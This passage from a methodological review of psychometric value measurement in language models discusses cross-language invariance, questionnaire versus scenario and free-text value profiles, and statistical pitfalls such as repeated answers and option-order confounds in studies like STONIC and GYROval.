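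- *Scalar invariance*: the intercepts are also equal. Only then can researchers compare average scores.

If the Arabic version of one of the three conformity items sounds stricter than the English one and every respondent therefore rates it 0.6 points lower, the conformity score falls by 0.2 in Arabic even though nobody values conformity less. Centring does not correct this, because the shift affects only one item. The shift also leaves the models' ranking on conformity unchanged, so finding the same ranking in English and Arabic does not rule out this problem.

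None of the multilingual studies described earlier reports such a test, and most of them could not have run one. The method needs many different respondents in each language, and repeated runs of one model do not count as different respondents. Even the 56 models in Meyer and colleagues' panel are too few for the complete 57-item PVQ-RR, because standard estimation requires more respondents than items. A feasible study would test one higher-order group of values at a time, with a few hundred models answering professionally translated items in both languages. Its statistical model would need to account for the same respondents appearing twice. Personas would be easier to obtain as respondents, but the test would then show whether a model portrays people consistently in both languages.

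The closest existing result compares models with people in one language. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* summarises a study by Dorner and colleagues (2023), who gave a 60-item personality inventory to three models. The models agreed too much with both ordinary and reverse-worded items, by up to 1.5 scale points, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. The five-trait model fitted badly even where Cronbach's alpha was acceptable. This is a failure at the configural level, so comparing those models' average scores with human ones would have had little meaning. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding analysis for Schwartz's values.

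Human surveys often fall short of the strictest level of invariance too. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) examined the 21-item PVQ in 20 countries of the European Social Survey and found metric but not scalar invariance, and only after merging some neighbouring values. Alemán and Woods (2016) concluded that the main value scales built from the World Values Survey are comparable only among a small number of rich democracies. Welzel and colleagues (2021) replied that critics overstate the problem. They argued that country averages should be judged by whether they relate to other facts about the countries as theory predicts, which these averages do. Meuleman and colleagues answered that a biased score can still correlate strongly with outside variables, so such correlations do not show that two countries' averages are comparable.

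The dispute matters for language models because many studies measure a model's distance from national averages. If Egyptian and Swedish respondents interpret a question differently, part of the gap between their averages is not a difference in values, and a model that scores closer to Sweden may share the Swedish interpretation of the question rather than Swedish values. Welzel's defence is also hard to extend to models, because it relies on decades of data linking national averages to wealth, democracy and fertility, and no comparable data exist for checking a model's score.

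### Whether there is a general factor of values

If most differences between models lay along one dimension, a single number could replace the whole profile. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across psychological questionnaires in general in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, one item at a time. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model, and one component explained 47.1% of the variation in these scores.

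The component does not seem to measure values. To find what distinguishes the items most closely related to it, the researchers used ratings of 289 items by psychology students who did not know the hypothesis. Models at one end were more willing to endorse statements about inner experience, such as feeling overwhelmed, while models at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. Inner experience and social desirability, together with four other rated properties, explained 22.1% of the variation between items, so much of the component remains unexplained. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less about items on topics such as mental imagery and inner speech, as one would expect if they disagree partly about whether an AI should claim experiences at all.

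Models from the same developer can score far apart on this dimension. The 50 models' scores ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4 Pro to 8.05 for a small Cohere model. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, so its distance from GPT-5.4 Pro was nearly two thirds of the whole range. Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (−7.54) were slightly further apart.

One of the 45 questionnaires, a 30-item version of the Schwartz Value Survey, allows a more direct check. Thirty-five models answered all of its items. The analysis retained three factors, and the first accounted for 20.2% of the variation in the answers, compared with 55.7% on a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress. This result doesn't suggest a dominant dimension of values, but it doesn't rule one out. Plisiecki and colleagues rotated the factors to make them easier to interpret and allowed them to correlate. Rotation spreads the variation over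 several factors, so a general tendency could appear only in the correlations among the three. The estimates are also unstable because there were only 35 respondents for 30 items.

No other study supports a general factor of values, and the usual methods are badly suited to finding one. Without centring, a factor on which every value has a positive weight could come from a bias towards high numbers. Centring makes such a factor impossible to find even if it exists, because each respondent's centred scores sum to zero. Their covariances with any factor therefore also sum to zero, so if some values have positive weights, others must have negative ones. Reversing the answer scale on half the items could distinguish a model with stronger values overall from one biased towards high numbers, since the first would choose low numbers on the reversed items.

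## Scenarios and free text compared with questionnaires

A questionnaire item usually makes it obvious which value it measures, so a model's rating of an item about power may only repeat what the model has learned to say about power. The rating may not show how the model would answer a user who plans to push a brother out of the family business. Researchers therefore also use scenario items, which describe a concrete situation and list possible actions or replies, or they let the model write its own reply. If a value profile describes something stable in a model, these tasks should produce roughly the same profile as the questionnaire.

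Early studies suggested that the values a model states might not predict how it rates actions or behaves. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025, cited by Didenko and colleagues) compared the weight a model gives to a value with its ratings of matching actions. The correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.3, and several were negative or not significant. In *Stick to your Role!*, the values models expressed correlated below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task.

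### How a choice or a reply becomes a value score

The simplest method is to write two options that stand for opposite values and count how often the model picks one of them. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. "Go" could count towards self-direction and "stay" towards conformity. A model that picks the self-directed option in 70 of 100 such scenarios scores 0.70. The options should differ only in the value they stand for, because any other difference that affects the model's choice could distort the score.

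Human readers or another model can label the values that a written reply expresses, but these labels may be a poor guide to who would agree with the text. *Value Portrait* checked two labelled collections, ValueNet and FULCRA, by asking people how similar sample texts were to their own thoughts and comparing the ratings with those people's values. Only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the FULCRA items matched their labels. Replies that GPT-4o wrote to express a given value did little better, with 11.25% matching the intended value.

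They then had GPT-4o write five varied replies to each of 104 real queries, without naming any values. The queries came from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. The 681 participants completed the 21-item PVQ, and an average of 46 of them rated each reply. A reply counts towards security if the people who liked it tended to score high on security, whether or not it mentions safety.

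This ties the items to people's values instead of a reader's impression, but some of the ties are probably accidental. Pairing 520 replies with ten values gives 5,200 correlations. With 46 raters, an unrelated reply and value will correlate at 0.3 or more about 2% of the time, so chance alone would produce roughly 110 positive links, compared with the 286 positive links used in the study described next.

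### Questionnaire profiles against likely replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares two profiles of each of eight open models: the smaller and larger versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. One profile came from the model's ratings on the 40-item and 21-item PVQ, with the answer scale presented in both directions. The other came from the probability the model assigned to the ready-made replies in *Value Portrait*, given the query.

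For a value *c*, the score is

score(c) = average over scenarios of [average of log P(reply | scenario) over the replies linked to c].

P is the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. Its logarithm is the sum of the log probabilities of the reply's successive word pieces. The method works without asking the model to assess itself and without a judge to label its text.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between the orders of the ten values.

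| Model | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 and replies | PVQ-21 and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .94 | .26 | .34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .88 | .10 | .24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .81 | .27 | .36 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .42 | .26 | −.11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .90 | .72 | .64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .46 | .45 | .40 |
| Qwen3 235B | .67 | .52 | .46 |
| Qwen3 30B | .85 | −.08 | −.10 |
| Average | .74 | .31 | .28 |

In every model, the two questionnaires agree with each other more closely than either agrees with the replies. With ten values, a correlation has to reach about .65 to be significant by itself, and only the .72 for Qwen2.5 72B does. The models differ a great deal. For Qwen2.5 7B, the replies match the PVQ-40 almost as well as the other questionnaire does, because the model's questionnaire answers are unstable.

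The scoring may explain some of the gap. If a model gives every word piece a probability of one half, a reply of 50 pieces has a log-probability of −34.7 and one of 60 pieces has −41.6, so values linked to longer replies score lower. The formula also averages each value over its own set of scenarios, so it partly compares easy queries with hard ones. When Song and colleagues corrected for length, some correlations changed, but the difference between the two kinds of agreement remained significant.

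In all eight models, power ranked higher among the replies than on the PVQ-40, and hedonism ranked lower. This suggests that power's usual last place on the questionnaire depends partly on asking about it directly. It does not show that the models secretly favour power, because a value ranked last can only stay there or rise when the measure changes.

### Whether models recognise the value behind an item

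On the PVQ-40, models give similar ratings to items that measure the same value, and researchers often read this as a sign of stable priorities. Song and colleagues calculated how much of the variation among a model's item scores depends on which value each item belongs to. The share averaged 53% on the questionnaire, compared with 23% when they assigned items to values at random. For the replies, it was about 4%, the same as with random assignment. When they used people's ratings instead of the models' probabilities, the share was 8.4%, compared with 2.3% by chance, so the links between replies and values carry a little information.

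One explanation is that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer all items on that subject alike. When given a questionnaire item and the definition of a value, the models could usually tell whether the item measured that value. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed matches and false alarms and is 1 for perfect performance, was 0.69 on the PVQ-40 and 0.09 on the *Value Portrait* replies. The second score is hard to interpret because a reply can be linked to a value solely because people who hold that value liked it. A reply linked to hedonism might not mention pleasure, for example, and then no reader could recognise the value from the text.

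In a more direct test, the researchers reworded the PVQ-40 to make the values less obvious. The share of variation due to the value fell from 53% to 43%. It fell in five of the eight models, which is not quite significant. The models still recognised the values nearly as well as before, with an F1 score of 0.63 instead of 0.70, so the rewording was a weak treatment and only a small effect would be expected.

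The result was clearer in four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, where the value behind an item explained 42% of the rating before tuning and 61% after. On the reworded items, it explained 45% both before and after. This fits the idea that post-training teaches a model how to respond when it recognises a value. Tuning also changed the probabilities of the replies in similar ways across the four pairs, but the values that rose or fell were not the ones that did so on the questionnaire. Four pairs are too few to reach the usual level of significance, even though all four changed in the same direction.

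Personas also affected questionnaire answers and replies differently. When told to answer as a young or right-wing person, for example, the models shifted their PVQ-40 answers in much the same direction as those groups differ from other Europeans. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity between the models' shifts and the human differences was 0.60 for the questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies.

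People's questionnaire scores, by contrast, did predict which replies they identified with, including among participants whom the researchers had held out of the analysis. But these people rated the replies, while the models' score measures how likely a model is to write each reply, and a person might agree with advice that they would never phrase that way. The low agreement in models could therefore reflect the difference between rating and writing as much as the difference between abstract and realistic items.

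### The same situations rated, chosen and answered freely

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, August 2026) separated these differences by giving models the same situations in several forms. The 5,144 situations come from four existing collections, including *Value Portrait*. The models rated ready-made replies one at a time, chose between pairs of replies in both orders, and wrote a short answer without seeing any options. They also completed the PVQ-40. The study covered 35 set-ups of open models, 20 instruction-tuned and 15 base, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

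In one case, GLM-4.7 Flash's answers differed widely depending on the test format. It gave its highest rating to a reply about personal growth and finding support, but in direct comparisons it always chose a different reply. In free text, it recommended a divorce lawyer and a plan.

To score the free-text answers, a program extracted the views in each one, and a second model judged whether those views supported or opposed each of Schwartz's ten values. In the 14 cases where the researchers could calculate both profiles, the median correlation between a model's PVQ-40 profile and its free-text profile was 0.04, with a range of −0.18 to 0.46. Agreement was higher between ratings and choices (0.73), choices and free text (0.50), and ratings and free text (0.44).

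The table ranks the values by their average score in each task. The number of set-ups differs between columns (14, 18, 23 and 34) because many models did not give usable answers to every task.

| Value | PVQ-40 | Rating replies | Choosing replies | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
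| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The PVQ-40 column shows the familiar profile, with self-direction, universalism and benevolence at the top. In free text, universalism drops to ninth and conformity rises to third. Power ranks last in both columns, and when it is excluded, the two rankings have a slight negative correlation (−0.17).

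Chetvergov and colleagues consider the near-zero correlation unsurprising, since the PVQ-40 and the situations have no items in common. Universalism, for example, ranked lower in free text, where the scorer found it in only 4.5% of answers, but those answers almost always supported it. A low score in free text can therefore mean that the subject rarely came up, whereas the PVQ has about the same number of items for each value. The highest-ranked value also varied with the situations. Security ranked first in the collections on AI risk and moral choices, conformity in the one on everyday dilemmas, and benevolence in *Value Portrait*.

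The higher correlation between ratings and choices is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both profiles use the same ready-made replies and value labels, so any error in the labels affects both. A comparison that does not use the labels is more convincing. In ten set-ups, all instruction-tuned, a model's ratings reliably predicted its later choices across the four collections, and it typically chose the reply it had rated higher about 73% of the time (counting a tie in the ratings as half). That is well above the 50% expected by chance, though about a quarter of choices still contradicted the rating.

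### How much depends on the scorer

Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same free answers in five ways, and the profiles changed substantially. Universalism ranked second from last under the main scorer and first under a method that classified the same extracted views with a different program. Power was among the bottom two values under only two of the five methods. Some of the variation comes from differing definitions. Three methods record only whether a value is present, so advice against bullying a subordinate may count as power, while the main scorer also records whether the text supports the value.

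Three people labelled 200 of the answers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The main scorer found no value in nearly half of the free-text answers. No model therefore met the researchers' standard for claiming that its ratings and free text express the same profile, and the researchers treat the correlations between the two as descriptive.

Free text has a clear advantage over questionnaires for base models. Most base models could not produce a usable rating, but nearly all wrote text that could be scored. In the 13 families with both a base and a tuned version, the two versions' free-text scores differed very little. The largest median difference was 0.025, on achievement, whereas average scores range from 0 for power to 0.15 for benevolence. This seems to conflict with Biedma and colleagues' finding that base models have no significant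 value orientation. But the similarity may come from the situations rather than from values acquired before post-training, since any sensible answer about a medical emergency will mention safety.

The models were most consistent in choosing their own earlier answers over the ready-made alternatives. They did so in all 17 set-ups with enough data, usually by a wide margin, including set-ups where the model's free-text profile differed from the profile of its choices. A model might choose its own answer because the style matches its own or because the answer is more specific than the alternatives, so this consistency need not involve values.

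### Scenarios in English and Russian

None of these comparisons varies the language. Didenko and colleagues varied it in GYROval, a set of 225 scenarios (including one accidental duplicate) published in September 2026. Each scenario offers two defensible options. Half of the set contrasts sacred with secular values, and the other half contrasts obedience with what the researchers call emancipative values, such as autonomy and equality. These axes are related to the Inglehart–Welzel map, but the scores are the share of secular or emancipative answers and cannot be placed on the map.

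Twenty models answered the scenarios in English, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several Russian models. Eleven of them also answered a Russian translation. Newer versions have since replaced most of the twenty.

The researchers measured whether the models keep their order between languages with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. With two rankings, it is related to the Spearman correlation by

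W = (1 + ρ) / 2,

so unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.5, not 0. Between English and Russian, W was 0.909, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.82. The average model's share of emancipative answers changed by 0.029 and its share of secular answers by 0.036. For comparison, the twenty models' overall shares in English range from 0.55 to 0.84.

A developer's home country did not predict how much its models shifted. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3 Max and two versions of GigaChat, made by the Russian bank Sber, shifted the most, while two models from the Russian company Yandex barely changed.

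### Why repeated answers do not count as evidence

Whether these shifts are statistically significant depends on whether each answer or each scenario counts as one observation. Didenko and colleagues tested each of the eleven models on both axes, making 22 comparisons. Eleven were significant after correction for multiple testing when they counted answers (about 3,200 per model and axis in each language), but none was when they counted scenarios (112 per axis). In the scenario analysis, two comparisons reached the 5% level before correction, and about one would be expected to by chance.

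The answers are so numerous because each model answered every scenario at least 30 times at temperature 0, where repeated runs are nearly identical. If a model changes its answer to three scenarios in Russian, 30 runs of each give 90 changed answers in the same direction. The extra 87 make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because they only confirm that the model repeats itself. A claim about the model's values in Russian requires evidence that it would also shift on a new set of scenarios, which repeated runs do not provide.

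Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + r(n − 1),

where *n* is the number of answers per scenario and *r* is how similar they are, from 0 to 1. The median *r* was 0.985. With 30 answers, the design effect is 1 + 0.985 × 29, or about 29.6. A model's 6,750 answers therefore contain about as much information as 228 independent ones, roughly the number of scenarios. Treating them as independent makes the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

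Language may still have an effect even though none of the shifts was significant. A shift of 0.029 is a net change of about three scenarios in 112, which a test of one model can easily miss. It could also be what remains after many changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Ten of the eleven models moved towards the emancipative side in Russian, which would be unusual if each moved at random. However, they all read the same translation, so a few options altered slightly in translation could have moved them together.

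### The effect of the assigned role

Each scenario put the model in one of four roles, and the share of emancipative or secular answers varied far more between roles than between languages.

| Role of the model | Average share, twenty models |
|---|---|
| Judging someone else's behaviour | 0.797 |
| Giving advice | 0.669 |
| Choosing on a person's behalf | 0.619 |
| Acting as an agent | 0.573 |

Models apparently approve of independence in other people more readily than they act on it themselves. On the emancipative axis, the gap between a model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring roles was 0.07 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.46 for GigaChat 2 Max. The gap also varied within a company, from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.25 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models' ranking also changed more between roles than between languages. On the emancipative axis, the average correlation between rankings was 0.65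 across roles and 0.90 across languages. On the secular axis, it was 0.35 across roles and 0.79 across languages.

This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Russian scenarios are translations of the English ones, while each role has its own scenarios. Didenko and colleagues estimated how well the rankings could agree if roles had no effect and only the scenarios differed. The observed correlations were 82% and 62% of that maximum. For language they were 90% and 79%, so role still matters more, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures. Didenko and colleagues also discuss *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), which similarly found that the context in which a model is deployed changes its expressed preferences more than paraphrasing does.

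### The second option

Didenko and colleagues conclude that the models' value profiles remain largely consistent across languages, but a flaw in the scenarios leaves this uncertain. An automatic check could identify the emancipative or secular option in 141 of the 225 items, and that option came second in 129 (91.5%) of them. The main experiment never varied the order of the options. A pilot study with both orders reportedly found no substantial effect, but the researchers kept no record of its size or of which models it covered.

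A model that tends to pick the second option will therefore look emancipative and secular. Suppose two models have no preference between the values, but one picks the second option 55% of the time and the other 75%. If they do the same in Russian, their ranking will not change, and W will be 1. In the real data, the average share of second options chosen in each role is within 0.006 of that role's value score, so the two can hardly be told apart. The second options are also longer on average and contain more hedging, which cautious assistants may favour regardless of the values expressed.

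The same models chose the second option much more often when judging than when acting, so the position of the options cannot fully explain their choices, and the content of the scenarios clearly matters. But the agreement between English and Russian rankings could come from values, position or both, and only a new run with the options reversed would separate the two effects.

The researchers also looked for supporting evidence in the internal activations of four open models. They found a direction that separates the two kinds of answer, and inserting it into a model reversed at least half of the model's choices. However, because of how the options were arranged, a direction that represents "choose the second option" would produce the same results.

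Even with a balanced order, W would apply only to how the models rank relative to each other. Didenko and colleagues did not examine whether each model keeps its own ranking of values, although they could have done so with the eight narrower values in the scenarios.

### The earlier Hofstede study

The same group had previously found much larger effects of language. In *Operationalizing Cultural Values in Language Models* (2025), which covered six models and five languages, one model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers did within one language. Didenko and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the format, and suggest that the earlier study's short attitude prompts made models more sensitive to language than detailed scenarios do.

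This is plausible, but the same paper elsewhere describes the earlier items as a concise situation followed by two substantive options, which weakens the explanation because the new items work the same way. The value framework, the models and the number of languages also changed. English and Russian might be closer to each other, for these models, than some of the earlier pairs. To isolate the format, one would put the same values to the same models in the same languages, both as attitudes and as scenarios.

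### What models write about political figures

A model's values can also show in whom it praises. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then analysed the moral assessments in the descriptions. Unlike a questionnaire, this task does not give the model a rating scale to misuse or statements about itself to agree with.

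Testing several models in several languages helps separate the effect of the developer from the effect of the language. Dokić, Pisker and Radišić (2025) could not do this in *Mirroring Cultural Dominance* because they put World Values Survey questions to four models, each only in its developer's language. In such a study, a difference between a Chinese and an American model may be due to asking one in Chinese and the other in English.

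Buyl and colleagues connect the differences between models to their developers. Didenko and colleagues note that one dimension accounted for 54.7% of the variation in the assessments, that their study had no human comparison group, and that it does not claim to identify causes. Because they centred the scores twice, the scores are relative. They can show that one model is kinder to a certain kind of politician than other models are, but not whether it is kinder than people would be. Warmth towards a politician is closer to a political attitude than to a basic value, so these results do not translate into a Schwartz profile.
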